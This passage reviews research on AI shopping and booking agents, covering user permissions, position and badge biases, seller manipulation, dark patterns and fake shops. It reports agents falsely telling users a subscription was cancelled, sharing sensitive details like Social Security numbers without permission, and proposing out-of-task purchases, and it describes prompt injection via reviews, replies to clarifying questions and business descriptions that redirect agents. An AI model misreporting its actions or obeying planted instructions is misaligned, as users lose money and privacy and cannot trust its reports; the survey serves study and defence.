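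An episode succeeds only if the agent places the order the user would have placed, shares nothing unnecessary, gets consent and approval where the instructions require them, stays within the budget and reports truthfully what it did. A question is necessary if the user has said she is undecided, if the service needs a detail she wants to be asked about, or if the price requires her approval. Every other question adds to the burden score. Liu keeps the success and burden scores separate because the user should decide how many interruptions she would accept to prevent a leaked detail.

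A simple program with hand-written rules reached 100% success without asking any needless questions, so the tasks are solvable with the information provided. Another program, which asked before every step, also reached 100% but asked 2.12 needless questions per episode. A third never asked and succeeded 51% of the time.

The 17 language models that Liu tested did worse, with success rates from 2% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 82% for Gemma 4 31B. The more successful models tended to ask fewer needless questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between success and burden. This is partly because the two smallest models often repeated the same question until they ran out of steps. Without them, the correlation was −0.61.

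The successful models also asked more of the necessary questions, so asking less doesn't necessarily make an agent more faithful. When Liu told two of the models not to bother the user, the success of each fell by four points. The better models seem better at recognising when a question is needed. The most common breach in the control episodes, which occurred in 22% of them, was sharing a detail when the user had asked the agent to get consent first. The service nearly always did need the detail, so the agent could probably have got permission by asking.

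The nine changes had very different effects, averaged over all the models.

| Change | Effect on success (points) | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| The form has two extra "recommended" fields | −14 | Episodes that shared an unneeded detail rose from 2.4% to 58% |
| A review contains instructions for AI assistants | −8 | When the review requested personal details, agents sent at least one in 41% of cases, up from 0.7% |
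| The user is undecided and wants to be asked | −4 | Agents asked in 46% of episodes |
| A pricier option has an urgency banner | −1 | Bookings of that option rose from 11% to 14% |
| A pricier option is sponsored and listed first | 0 | Bookings of that option rose from 11% to 12% |
| An optional extra is already selected | 0 | Agents bought more unwanted extras but forgot fewer wanted ones |
| The memory holds an outdated preference | 0 | Choices that broke the current requirement went from 19% to 21% |
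| The user repeats a requirement midway | +2 | Agents less often booked the cheapest, unsuitable option |
| The user adds a requirement midway | +10 | Only one option still met every requirement, which made the choice easier |

The form did the most damage, though its only tricks were the word "recommended" and a few nudges. In 24% of episodes with the longer form, the agent shared something sensitive, such as a Social Security number or a health condition. An agent could therefore book the right hotel and still go far beyond its permission. Sponsorship and urgency had little effect, but the user had told the agent to take the cheapest suitable option. Liu didn't test whether they would have more effect if the instruction were vaguer.

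Liu also tested whether agents could cancel a subscription when the platform tried to stop them with a warning, a discount, an offer to pause and an exit survey. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. When the user had not ruled them out but had still said "Please cancel", agents accepted a discount or a pause in 168 of 1,343 attempts. All 168 came from four of the 17 models.

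Across both versions, agents failed to cancel 440 times, and in 184 of those cases they told the user that they had succeeded. The smallest model made 108 of these false reports, but larger models made them too. The user would go on paying for a service she believed she had cancelled. Approving each step wouldn't necessarily protect her, because the report she reads afterwards is false.

Liu tried two remedies on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 9B, and both helped only a little. A checklist of what the test measures raised the models' success by nine and five points respectively. A filter that hid promotional labels, banners, reviews and optional form fields raised it by five and four points, though the Qwen gain could be chance. The filter sharply cut unnecessary sharing but couldn't make an agent ask for consent, because the user sets that rule. The best result closed only 15% of the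 gap between the model and the rule-based program.

Liu tested only models with publicly available weights, not the leading closed models. Liu also ran them with extended reasoning off or set low, which may have worsened their results. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to the best agents available now. The comparisons between conditions are more informative, because they show that a model can choose well and still exceed its permission. A model that passes a test of shopping accuracy could still share information without permission.

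### Whether asking more is safer

The program that asked before every step was perfectly faithful because Liu's scripted user always answers correctly and never gets tired. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

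One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Average number of requests | Out-of-task actions blocked |
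|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model referred some actions | 10.0 | 54% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 133 of the 199 out-of-task actions they were asked about. Yan's study cannot show why they approved so many, because the three designs differed in several ways. Yan also added participants to this group after the original random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

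The group with the most requests blocked the most actions, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that asking fewer questions is safer. But that group still approved 40% of the actions that went too far. Those approvals may not all have been mistakes, since someone who approves a lounge pass has given permission for it and may want one. Yan treats whether an action is outside the task as separate from whether the participant likes it. Even so, the approvals show how easily an agent can enlarge its task by proposing things, and a user's approval doesn't show that they would have wanted the action without the suggestion.

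Eighteen decisions in about eleven minutes is too short a test of fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a longer session, with a reviewer who judges a set number of requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each further one. When that number was 25, referring 64% of a coding agent's actions to the reviewer let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while referring all of them let through 57%. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan has no human data on how quickly people's attention declines, so it shows only that asking about everything can be less safe than asking selectively if people tire fast enough.

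Asking a question can also expose an agent to attack. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were much easier to hijack through the reply to a clarifying question. The success rate of attacks on OpenAI's o3 rose from 1.8% to 34.0%.

Asking more questions is not always safer. The evidence favours removing questions whose answers would change neither the agent's choice nor what it is permitted to do, but it doesn't support a general cut. The agent could usefully ask the traveller whether saving ten minutes is worth $25. It should ask separately before giving the hotel her passport number, because if one long message covered both, she might approve the data request while thinking about the price.

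### What users can settle in advance

Users can avoid some interruptions by setting permissions beforehand, if the product allows it. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of 22 large technology and AI companies in October 2026 and found 30 products to audit, from 18 of the companies. Of the 28 products to which the control could apply, 19 let users require approval before an agent acts, and 21 of 28 let them limit which apps, sites, files or networks it can reach.

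However, the documentation stated the default for only 40% of the settings Kochar and colleagues found. A traveller may therefore be able to require approval for a booking but have no way to find out what the agent does if she leaves the setting alone. Kochar and colleagues recorded what companies document and didn't test whether the controls work. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed systems for user permissions with five commercial agents and also found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

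Kochar and colleagues built a travel-booking prototype to show how much the default matters. The agent searches for flights, holds a hotel room, buys a non-refundable ticket and sends passport details to the airline, and the platform adds fare tracking and a newsletter. When the platform's defaults counted as consent, four of these six actions went ahead without the user's approval. In the stricter version, the agent has to ask before doing anything the user hasn't explicitly allowed, and it declines the action if the user isn't available. The researchers warn that too many such controls could exhaust people, as cookie banners have.

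A strict default also causes problems when the user is away. If hotel C has one room left while the traveller is on a plane, the agent may lose the room by waiting for her or exceed its permission by buying a non-refundable booking. She could allow it in advance to make any free, refundable reservation under $200 and require approval for everything else. The agent could then hold C and ask her after she lands whether the shorter walk is worth $25. A signed mandate could later prove that she had set those limits, but she would still have to choose them, which she can only do well if she knows what the agent does by default.

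## Choices swayed by things the user does not care about

An agent can act within its permissions and still choose hotel C only because it was at the top of the page. Position on the page is an irrelevant feature, meaning a property of the display or the offer that the user has no reason to care about.

### The invariance condition

By definition, a faithful choice stays the same when only an irrelevant feature changes. This invariance condition is the easiest part of the definition to test because the tester doesn't need to know what the user wants. Suppose the agent books hotel C when C is listed first and hotel B when B is listed first. Unless the traveller ranks the two equally, one of those bookings was wrong, whichever hotel she prefers.

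An agent can pass the test without being faithful. For example, an agent that always books the most expensive room, wherever it appears on the page, would pass.

Agents also vary from run to run. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, notes that the same question may produce a reply with five brands or fifteen. The condition therefore has to apply to probabilities, so that changing an irrelevant feature leaves each option's chance of selection unchanged. An agent that books C in half of its runs in either order is choosing randomly but has no position bias. One that books C in 70% of runs when C comes first and 30% when C comes second has a systematic bias, which a single run in each order could easily miss. This version of the condition allows the agent to toss a coin between two hotels that the traveller ranks equally, but not to always take the first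 one, because the platform would then decide every such choice by how it orders the hotels.

Averaging over trials can completely hide a model's bias. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) found that one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, chose the first of two products in about 97% of trials. Since each product came first in half the trials, the model chose each about half the time, as if it were indifferent between them.

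A bias like this can arise without anyone intending it. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, trained three small models to choose between two products labelled with the names of invented shops, and always rewarded the choice that better met the request. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models went on to choose that shop in 70% to 75% of new pairs in which both products were equally good. When the name was on the better product only half the time, they learned no preference. The models had learned to rely on the shop's name as a shortcut. They could plausibly learn a similar shortcut about position, since search engines usually put better results at the top.

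### Eight products in a mock shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied how a product's position on the page affects an agent's choice. They used ACES, a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot and instructions to choose something suitable for a typical person. It can't open product pages, but the screenshot contains everything it needs to choose.

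Some of the tests had one correct answer. When the instructions gave a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models almost never chose wrong. They did worse when the instructions didn't say what to look for. In one test, the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time, and the older GPT-4o failed 71.7% of the time. GPT-4o also missed a 1% discount on an otherwise identical product in more than a quarter of trials. The models made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

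For the main experiment, the researchers generated 500 scenarios in each category. In every scenario they shuffled the products, changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. The random order means that better products were no more likely to be at the top. They then analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

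score = position effect + tag effects + (price weight × log of price) + (rating weight × rating) + (review weight × log of number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

probability of choosing a product = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) for all eight products

Here exp(score) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the score. The score is a weighted sum like the one for the hotels, except that the researchers estimate the weights from the agent's choices.

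For Claude Sonnet 4, the estimated effect of being in the top row was 1.224, which means a product there had about 3.4 times (exp(1.224)) the odds of selection it would have had directly below. If the other products' scores don't change, moving a product with a 10% chance of selection from the bottom row to the top raises its chance to 27%. The uncertainty range for the odds ratio is roughly 3.1 to 3.7, so random variation can't explain the effect. Given eight identical products, the model would choose one from the top row about 77% of the time.

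| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the top row on the odds | × 3.4 | × 2.8 | × 1.4 |
| Favoured columns | Second and third | First | Third and fourth |
| A 10% chance after adding "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| A 10% chance after adding "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The models marked down sponsored products, which can also make a choice unfaithful. The hurried traveller is best off in hotel C even though C pays for placement, and an agent that penalises the label might send her to B. Sponsors usually also pay for a prominent position, which can outweigh the penalty. For Claude Sonnet 4, a sponsored product in the top row would still have about three times the odds of being chosen as the same product without the label in the bottom row.

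Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference to their position bias. When the researchers also told them to prioritise price, the agents gave more weight to price and less to "Overall Pick", but some position bias remained. With a plain text list instead of screenshots, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 still favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third, so the bias doesn't come only from how the models process screenshots.

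The bias can also change without warning. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top row. An operator that had compensated for the first bias would have made the second one worse.

### Newer models, and agents that have to search

In a later version of the ACES study, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again found that the effect of a product's position differed between models, and that the models were less likely to choose sponsored products and much more likely to choose products the platform endorsed.

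Order can also influence a search agent because the agent may stop reading before it reaches the better option. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked ten models questions about fictional people and events. The first page of results had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. Each agent could take three actions, such as searching or opening a document, before answering. Putting the misleading document ahead of the correct one increased wrong answers by 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Xiao and Yu detected an order effect in nine of the ten models, but in only one when they supplied all the evidence in full at the start.

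The two models went wrong in different ways. In the trials where the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened the correct document in only 58 of 200 trials, but never gave the wrong answer after opening it. GPT-5.6 Sol opened it in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those. Reading more would probably help an agent that fails like Opus 5, but not one that fails like GPT-5.6 Sol.

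The order effect mostly disappeared here when agents had all the evidence, but persisted in ACES's text lists. One likely reason is that Xiao and Yu's questions had right answers, whereas several toothpastes may suit a typical person about equally well, so position can influence the choice more. Buecheler and colleagues' results fit this explanation. GPT-4o chose the first product in 56% of all their trials, but in about 65% of those where little else distinguished the two products. Position should therefore matter more when an agent chooses between hotels B and C than between B and a noisy hotel at $400.

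In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), however, most models showed little position bias when choosing songs from a display with 48 positions, and people showed more.

### Prices, ratings and nudges

Prices and ratings are usually relevant, so an agent should respond to them, but it can give them more weight than the user would. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured this with ABxLab, software that alters a shopping website's pages before the agent reads them. The agent chose between two similar products, and in some trials one carried an extra sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and gave the basic version of the task to 30 people.

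A higher rating increased a product's chance of selection by 21 to 81 percentage points for 15 of the models, compared with 5 points for people. When ratings were equal, price often became the main influence, and Llama 4 Maverick became 93 points more likely to choose the cheaper product. When ratings and prices were both equal, the added sentences shifted choices by roughly 10 to 60 points in 14 of the models. They shifted people's choices by about 10 points, but in the basic version, where prices and ratings still differed. In the small human sample, only the effect of the added sentences was clearly distinguishable from chance.

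Some of those shifts don't breach the invariance condition. The ten sentences included "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and a warning that the product couldn't be returned, both of which a sensible shopper would take into account. The average effect therefore combines responses to useful information with responses to sales talk.

Cherep and colleagues also described the user to the agents. When they indicated that she didn't trust experts, expert recommendations had almost no effect. But the agents tended to treat her preferences as all-or-nothing instead of weighing them against other considerations. If she was on a tight budget, price dominated and the agents largely disregarded other differences. Hotel B suits the thrifty traveller best, but an agent told only that she has a "tight budget" may book the noisy hotel A because it costs $30 less.

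More reasoning doesn't reliably protect an agent from nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent agents based on six models to a simulated grocery shop to choose one of two products in each of six categories. Sometimes the shop preselected one product, and sometimes it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product got the nudge, so an agent that ignored the nudges would choose the nudged product about half the time. With reasoning switched off, agents kept the preselected product in about 92% of choices and took the labelled one in 96%. With high reasoning, the figures were 86% and 98%.

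In November 2026, *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues) adapted the experiment for decision models, a newer kind of AI system. A decision model gives each option in a list a probability instead of generating text, which makes it much faster and cheaper than a language model. A complete shopping trip took 5.8 seconds on average and cost about a tenth of a cent.

| Decision model | Chose the preselected product | Chose the product with the satisfaction label |
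|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 99.9% | 82% |
| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 99.4% | 96% |

Without a nudge, the three decision models chose the target product 47% to 49% of the time. The preselection affected all three more than the label did, while the opposite was true of the language models. Kaltenpoth and colleagues link this difference to the decision models' lack of deliberation. However, the comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used slightly different software and instructions.

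The shopper in these experiments had expressed no preference between the two products, so the results don't show that a preselection would override what a user wants. Even so, a shop that can sway nearly every such choice could sell a great deal of whichever product earns it the most.

Redesigning the model may fix some of these biases. *Maya a1* (2026) tested a decision model called Laya on 82 classification questions with five options each. Laya changed its answer on 31.7% of the questions when the order of the options changed, compared with 2.4% for a language model. A version redesigned to lay out the options differently never changed its answer on these questions. Redesign is more promising than a prompt that tells the model to ignore the order, although choosing between hotels is harder than classification.

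### When a badge is evidence

Suppose the platform puts a "best seller" badge on hotel C. The badge might be useful evidence, because many guests may have chosen C for reasons that don't appear in its listing, such as clean rooms. It might also add no information, if the platform gives it to any hotel that pays or if the agent already has the booking figures. Whether the agent should respond depends on whether it can learn anything new from the badge about this traveller's preferences.

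ACES can't settle whether the agents were wrong to favor products tagged "Overall Pick". The researchers assigned the tag at random, so it carried no information in the experiment, but the agents had no way of knowing that, and on a real site it might well reflect quality. The weight the agents gave the tag is harder to defend, and few users would accept it if they saw it. According to the fitted model, Claude Sonnet 4 would be as likely to choose a product with the tag at a 92% higher price as the same product without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure is 138%.

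Buecheler and colleagues measured such effects directly. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, "A popular choice" was worth 0.7% of the price, while a claim that the product was the best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers, was worth 12.9%. For coffee machines, a recommendation from relevant experts was worth 21.6%, but one from "audio experts" was worth only 1.9%. GPT-4o was therefore responding partly to the sentence's relevance, as it should.

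But GPT-4o also responded to wording that added no information. It would accept a price 22.3% higher for headphones described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than for ones described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two descriptions are equivalent, so this preference clearly breaches the invariance condition. Llama-3.3-70B showed no such preference.

Putting a price on a badge's influence also helps show whether that influence is too large for a particular user. The thrifty traveller is $12.50 better off with B than with C. If the badge suggests that C is cleaner, C becomes the faithful choice if she would pay $15 for that, but the agent should still book B if she would pay only $5. A best-seller claim worth 12.9% of the price would be worth about $25 on a $195 room, enough to make the agent book C in either case. This example is only illustrative, because Buecheler and colleagues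 tested headphones and coffee machines, and the same claim's effect on Claude Sonnet's choices was equivalent to just 1.8% of the price.

The name of a website can also sway an agent's choice. In Song and colleagues' hotel searches, ten of the 12 models favoured results from Booking.com and half avoided Expedia, even when the results met the same requirements. Across hotels, shopping and academic papers, they also compared results from favoured and disfavoured sites when one result met one requirement fewer than the other. When the agent selected only one of the two, it typically selected the worse result 68% of the time if it came from the favoured site, but only 2% of the time if it came from the disfavoured site.

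A site's name could be a reasonable clue when something is missing from the listing. Song and colleagues noticed agents justifying a choice by saying that a shop usually had low prices. If the agents were using the name only to guess the missing price, supplying the price should have removed the preference. In a test with shopping results, adding the same price to both products weakened the preference in all five models, but they still chose the favoured shop in 59% to 94% of cases. They might have inferred something about returns or reliability from the name, but the user hadn't asked about either.

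### Whether concentration shows unfaithfulness

Agents may send most of their users to the same few products. In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model in 45% of fitness watch trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25%. Some stapler brands never sold. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) suggests that language models reproduce average preferences from their training data, and that different models behave alike because they share much of that data.

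Concentration is a concern for competition, but it doesn't by itself show that agents are unfaithful. The ACES agents received the same request in every trial, which was to choose something for a typical person. If one watch was the best choice for that person, a perfectly faithful agent would have picked it over the other seven every time.

Market shares can't show how well choices match users' preferences, even when the users differ. If 50 of 100 travellers are thrifty and should get hotel B, and the other 50 are hurried and should get hotel C, an agent that books C for everyone fails half of them. An agent that books C for every thrifty traveller and B for every hurried one fails all of them, yet each hotel gets the right share. A tester therefore has to compare each booking with that traveller's preferences.

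Sudden changes in market share are better evidence. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, Allouah and colleagues saw sales shift substantially between products, even though the products and instructions were the same. Unless the products were about equally good for the typical buyer, at least one version of the model was often choosing the wrong product.

Agreement between agents is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because they may share a bias. The models that Song and colleagues tested largely agreed on which websites to favour. A traveller who asks a second agent to check the first one's booking may get the same hotel just because both agents favour the same website.

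## Manipulation by sellers and platforms

Manipulation means influencing an agent's choice by any means other than giving it true evidence relevant to the user's preferences. Anyone who can trigger an agent's bias can profit from it. If agents favour the first hotel on a page, the platform can charge more for that position, and if certain phrases sway them, hotels can learn to write those phrases.

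### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A hotel that publishes noise readings for its rooms gives the agent information. If it adds that thick windows matter more than distance from the road, it is persuading honestly, because the argument rests on facts that bear on what the traveller wants. Moving the readings from a photograph into a table that software can read is ordinary listing optimisation. It may win the hotel more bookings, but only by helping the agent find relevant evidence.

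A seller can manipulate an agent with a true description. Suppose hotel A, the noisy one, writes that it has "rooms overlooking a peaceful courtyard", but only four of its sixty rooms overlook it. The agent wrongly concludes that the traveller will probably sleep well there. To check for manipulation, a tester can add the fact that the other 56 rooms face the street and run the request again. The description was manipulative if the agent switches to hotel B, but not if it still books A. Hotels therefore don't have to list every flaw, only those that would change the agent's choice.

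A true notice that C has one room left is a good reason to book soon, but at best weak evidence that C suits the traveller better than B. It therefore informs an agent that had already chosen C and now books promptly, but mostly manipulates one that switches from B to C because of it. An invented notice manipulates the agent in both cases. It might lead the hurried traveller's agent to the right hotel, but it would push the thrifty traveller's agent towards the wrong one.

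Models respond differently to scarcity messages. When two matched products had the same price, Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the one with "only a few left" in 95% of trials and Claude Sonnet chose it in 19%. GPT-4o dropped this preference once the scarce product cost 1.6% more. In a Brown University thesis, Shulman also found that scarcity messages had little effect on a shopping agent, although "Buy Now" buttons and signs of popularity did affect it. But an agent may still repeat a scarcity message to its user even if the message doesn't affect its choice. In *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam*, the security company F-Secure describes asking ChatGPT about a sweater from a fraudulent shop. ChatGPT repeated the shop's claims of a "retirement sale" and only six sweaters left, and gave a mild warning about bad reviews.

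Some definitions of manipulation require intent. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), which tests agents in an environment called TrickyArena, describes dark patterns as designs that "aim to deceive or manipulate users" for the owner's benefit. Intent is a poor test for a platform that tries thousands of layouts and keeps whichever earns the most. The platform may exploit a bias that nobody at the company knows about, which leaves the user no better off than if the company had intended it. An alphabetical list that happens to favour hotel A is different, since nobody chose or kept it for its effect on the agent.

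### Descriptions written for a model

Allouah and colleagues used ACES, their mock shop, to measure what a seller can gain by rewriting a product description. They ran 200 trials with eight products in shuffled positions and picked one that had sold. A second model, acting for that product's seller, received the page, the product's features and every competitor's share of sales. It rewrote the description under instructions not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The researchers then reran the same 200 trials with the new text.

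The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and product category, though a change of a few points could easily go undetected in 200 trials. In the other six, the share rose by 9 to 24 points. Those are large gains from one attempt at rewriting a few lines, although they might shrink if every seller did the same.

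The gains don't prove that the rewriting was manipulation, because the second model worked from the product's list of features and may have added useful facts that the original description left out. Buecheler and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of wording. They had a language model write twelve truthful versions of one description, all with the same facts and sales claims, and measured how much more GPT-4o would pay for the product. The premium ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%, which would be about $4.50 to $15.60 on hotel C's $195 room. The thrifty traveller is $12.50 better off with B, so the most effective wording would send her to C, but the least effective would not. The experiment used only one pair of products, but it suggests that a seller can profit from wording without adding any information.

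Finding effective wording takes little skill. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine sales claims, then retested the strongest. Its effect, measured as a share of the price, was 13.3 percentage points larger than the average for the nine.

### Planted instructions and fast replies

A language model receives both the user's request and a seller's page as text, and it can treat something on the page as an instruction. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection, and anyone who can write a review can try it.

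*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt injection and older sales tricks in a simulated market where agents for customers deal with agents for restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating, and a restaurant missing either one has no value to them. In the manipulation tests, a business's description contained fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about rivals, or text disguised as system instructions.

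Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it too, though the more aggressive injected instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the manipulative business. The attacks were fixed and fairly crude, so resisting them is weak evidence that a model would resist a seller who keeps trying new ones.

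The same models also favored the first offer they received, even without deceptive text. When offers arrived one after another, agents took the first 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first generally gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The smallest advantage was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors. Sonnet 4.5, which had been the hardest to manipulate with words, took the first offer every time in some conditions.

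An agent that accepts the first offer without comparing later ones may miss a better one. This may also help explain why agents did worse when they had more options. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that larger searches brought in more unsuitable businesses, some of which replied early.

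A quick reply helps someone who needs a plumber at midnight, but a traveller booking a hotel for next month gains nothing from an offer that arrives two seconds sooner. A hotel that invests in speed to exploit the agent's habit of favouring early offers is manipulating the agent under the definition used here. The simplest remedy is for the agent to wait until a set deadline, then compare all the offers it has received.

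### Fake deals and fake shops

Some sellers lie about the deal or about who they are. *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test of nine models across 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. Only Claude Opus never bought the fake deal. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

Fake shops are harder to detect because everything on the page can be consistent. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported that scammers use AI to copy real shops and that agents often can't tell the difference. According to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026), the data company Spokeo found 65 fake sites imitating 60 brands. The same article reported that another company, Podqi, found that over 18% of chatbot answers pointed to fraudulent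 or invalid websites. An invalid address may just be a dead link, so this figure is not a rate of fraud.

Android Authority's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products* reports that fake copies of two British retailers' websites, Russell & Bromley's and Dunelm's, appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January 2026 and no longer existed as a separate retailer, but people were still looking for its website, and scammers provided a fake one. Customers who ordered lost their money and exposed their payment details.

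Models will also recommend a company that has never existed. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes research that placed an invented company beside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs. Only Claude Fable 5 consistently left it out and explained that it couldn't verify the company. Agents may therefore be getting better at spotting invented companies, although a scammer who copies a real brand may be harder to catch, because an agent will find more information about a real name than an invented one.

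### Deceptive pages and truthful steering

A real shop can also deceive through the design of its pages. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks with dark patterns, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. A shop might add a vase to an order for flowers, show a false countdown or make the cheaper option hard to reach. An agent could always complete the user's task while avoiding the trap.

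On the generated sites, dark patterns led agents to the unwanted outcome between 60% and 79% of the time, compared with 31% for people doing the same tasks. Without the dark patterns, the agents completed nearly every task and never produced the unwanted outcome. Obstruction, which makes a choice harder than it needs to be, was the most effective type. People probably do better partly because they have seen dark patterns before.

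In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) examined a subtler case, in which the marketplace contains no false information. They built nine mock marketplaces, including one for short stays, and gave each task exactly one best product. Each marketplace had a neutral version and one that used eight common commercial methods, such as paid placement, favourable ranking, urgency messages and "drip pricing", which reveals part of the cost late. The products and prices were identical in both versions, and the agent could find every fact it needed before buying.

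Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3% of the time in the manipulative ones. When the researchers tested the methods separately, paid placement did the most damage. It lowered the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, run with little reasoning, from 100% to 63%. In another test, they moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. The agent then opened the product's page in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from none. Prominence therefore changed how the agent judged the product, as well as making it easier to find.

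In the drip pricing test, one product's search result showed the price of a basic version, and the price of the version the user wanted appeared only on the product's own page. GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, and it was the drip-priced one every time. A hidden $10 fee at hotel C would work the same way.

Li and colleagues distinguish this kind of steering from an attack because the marketplace is working as its owner intended, but the owner's intent makes no difference under the definition of manipulation used here. The researchers chose the favoured products at random, so being at the top of the page was no evidence that a product was good. But their scoring treats buying the second-best of 70 products as the same failure as buying the worst, so the fall to 17.3% overstates how much worse off users would be.

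### Why the studies disagree about stronger models

Cuvin and colleagues concluded that larger models and longer reasoning make agents more vulnerable to manipulation, but Li and colleagues found the reverse. Liu's evidence is less direct because it links a model's faithfulness to how little the model bothers the user.

| Study | What the website did | What the researchers counted | How the models compared |
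|---|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues | Deceived the agent or obstructed it | Whether the trap worked, even if the task failed | More capable models fell for more traps, or about as many |
| Liu | Promoted options and asked for unneeded data | Correct orders with no breach of the user's rules | The more faithful models were also the least intrusive |
| Li and colleagues | Steered the agent without false facts | Purchases of the single best product | More capable models bought it more often |

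Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers counted. As Qwen-2.5-VL grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the share of traps that worked rose from 38.5% to 73.7%, but the share of tasks completed also rose, from 11.7% to 38.6%. The smallest model's two figures add up to only about 50%, so in at least about half of its attempts it neither finished the task nor triggered the trap. Some of those attempts probably failed before the trap could matter. The same sum for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 54% with very little reasoning and 98% with a great deal. A more competent agent can therefore fall into more traps, whereas in Liu's test an agent had to be competent to score at all.

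Cuvin and colleagues describe a task in which a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular air fryer. With little reasoning, Gemini treated the pop-up as ordinary marketing, closed it, and bought a different air fryer. With more reasoning, it closed the pop-up too, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a clue to a worthwhile product. Extra reasoning can give a false claim more chances to influence the result. It is more likely to help when all the facts are true but hard to find, as in CAVEAT, where GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 52% of runs with little reasoning and 90% with a lot.

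The results also depend on the age of the models. In CAVEAT, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost never bought the best product when the marketplace steered them, and GPT-5.5 was the first to improve. Cuvin and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so their results are poor evidence about current models. Even among the four models they ran in the same software, the traps worked least often on GPT-5 (71%) and most often on GPT-4o (79%).

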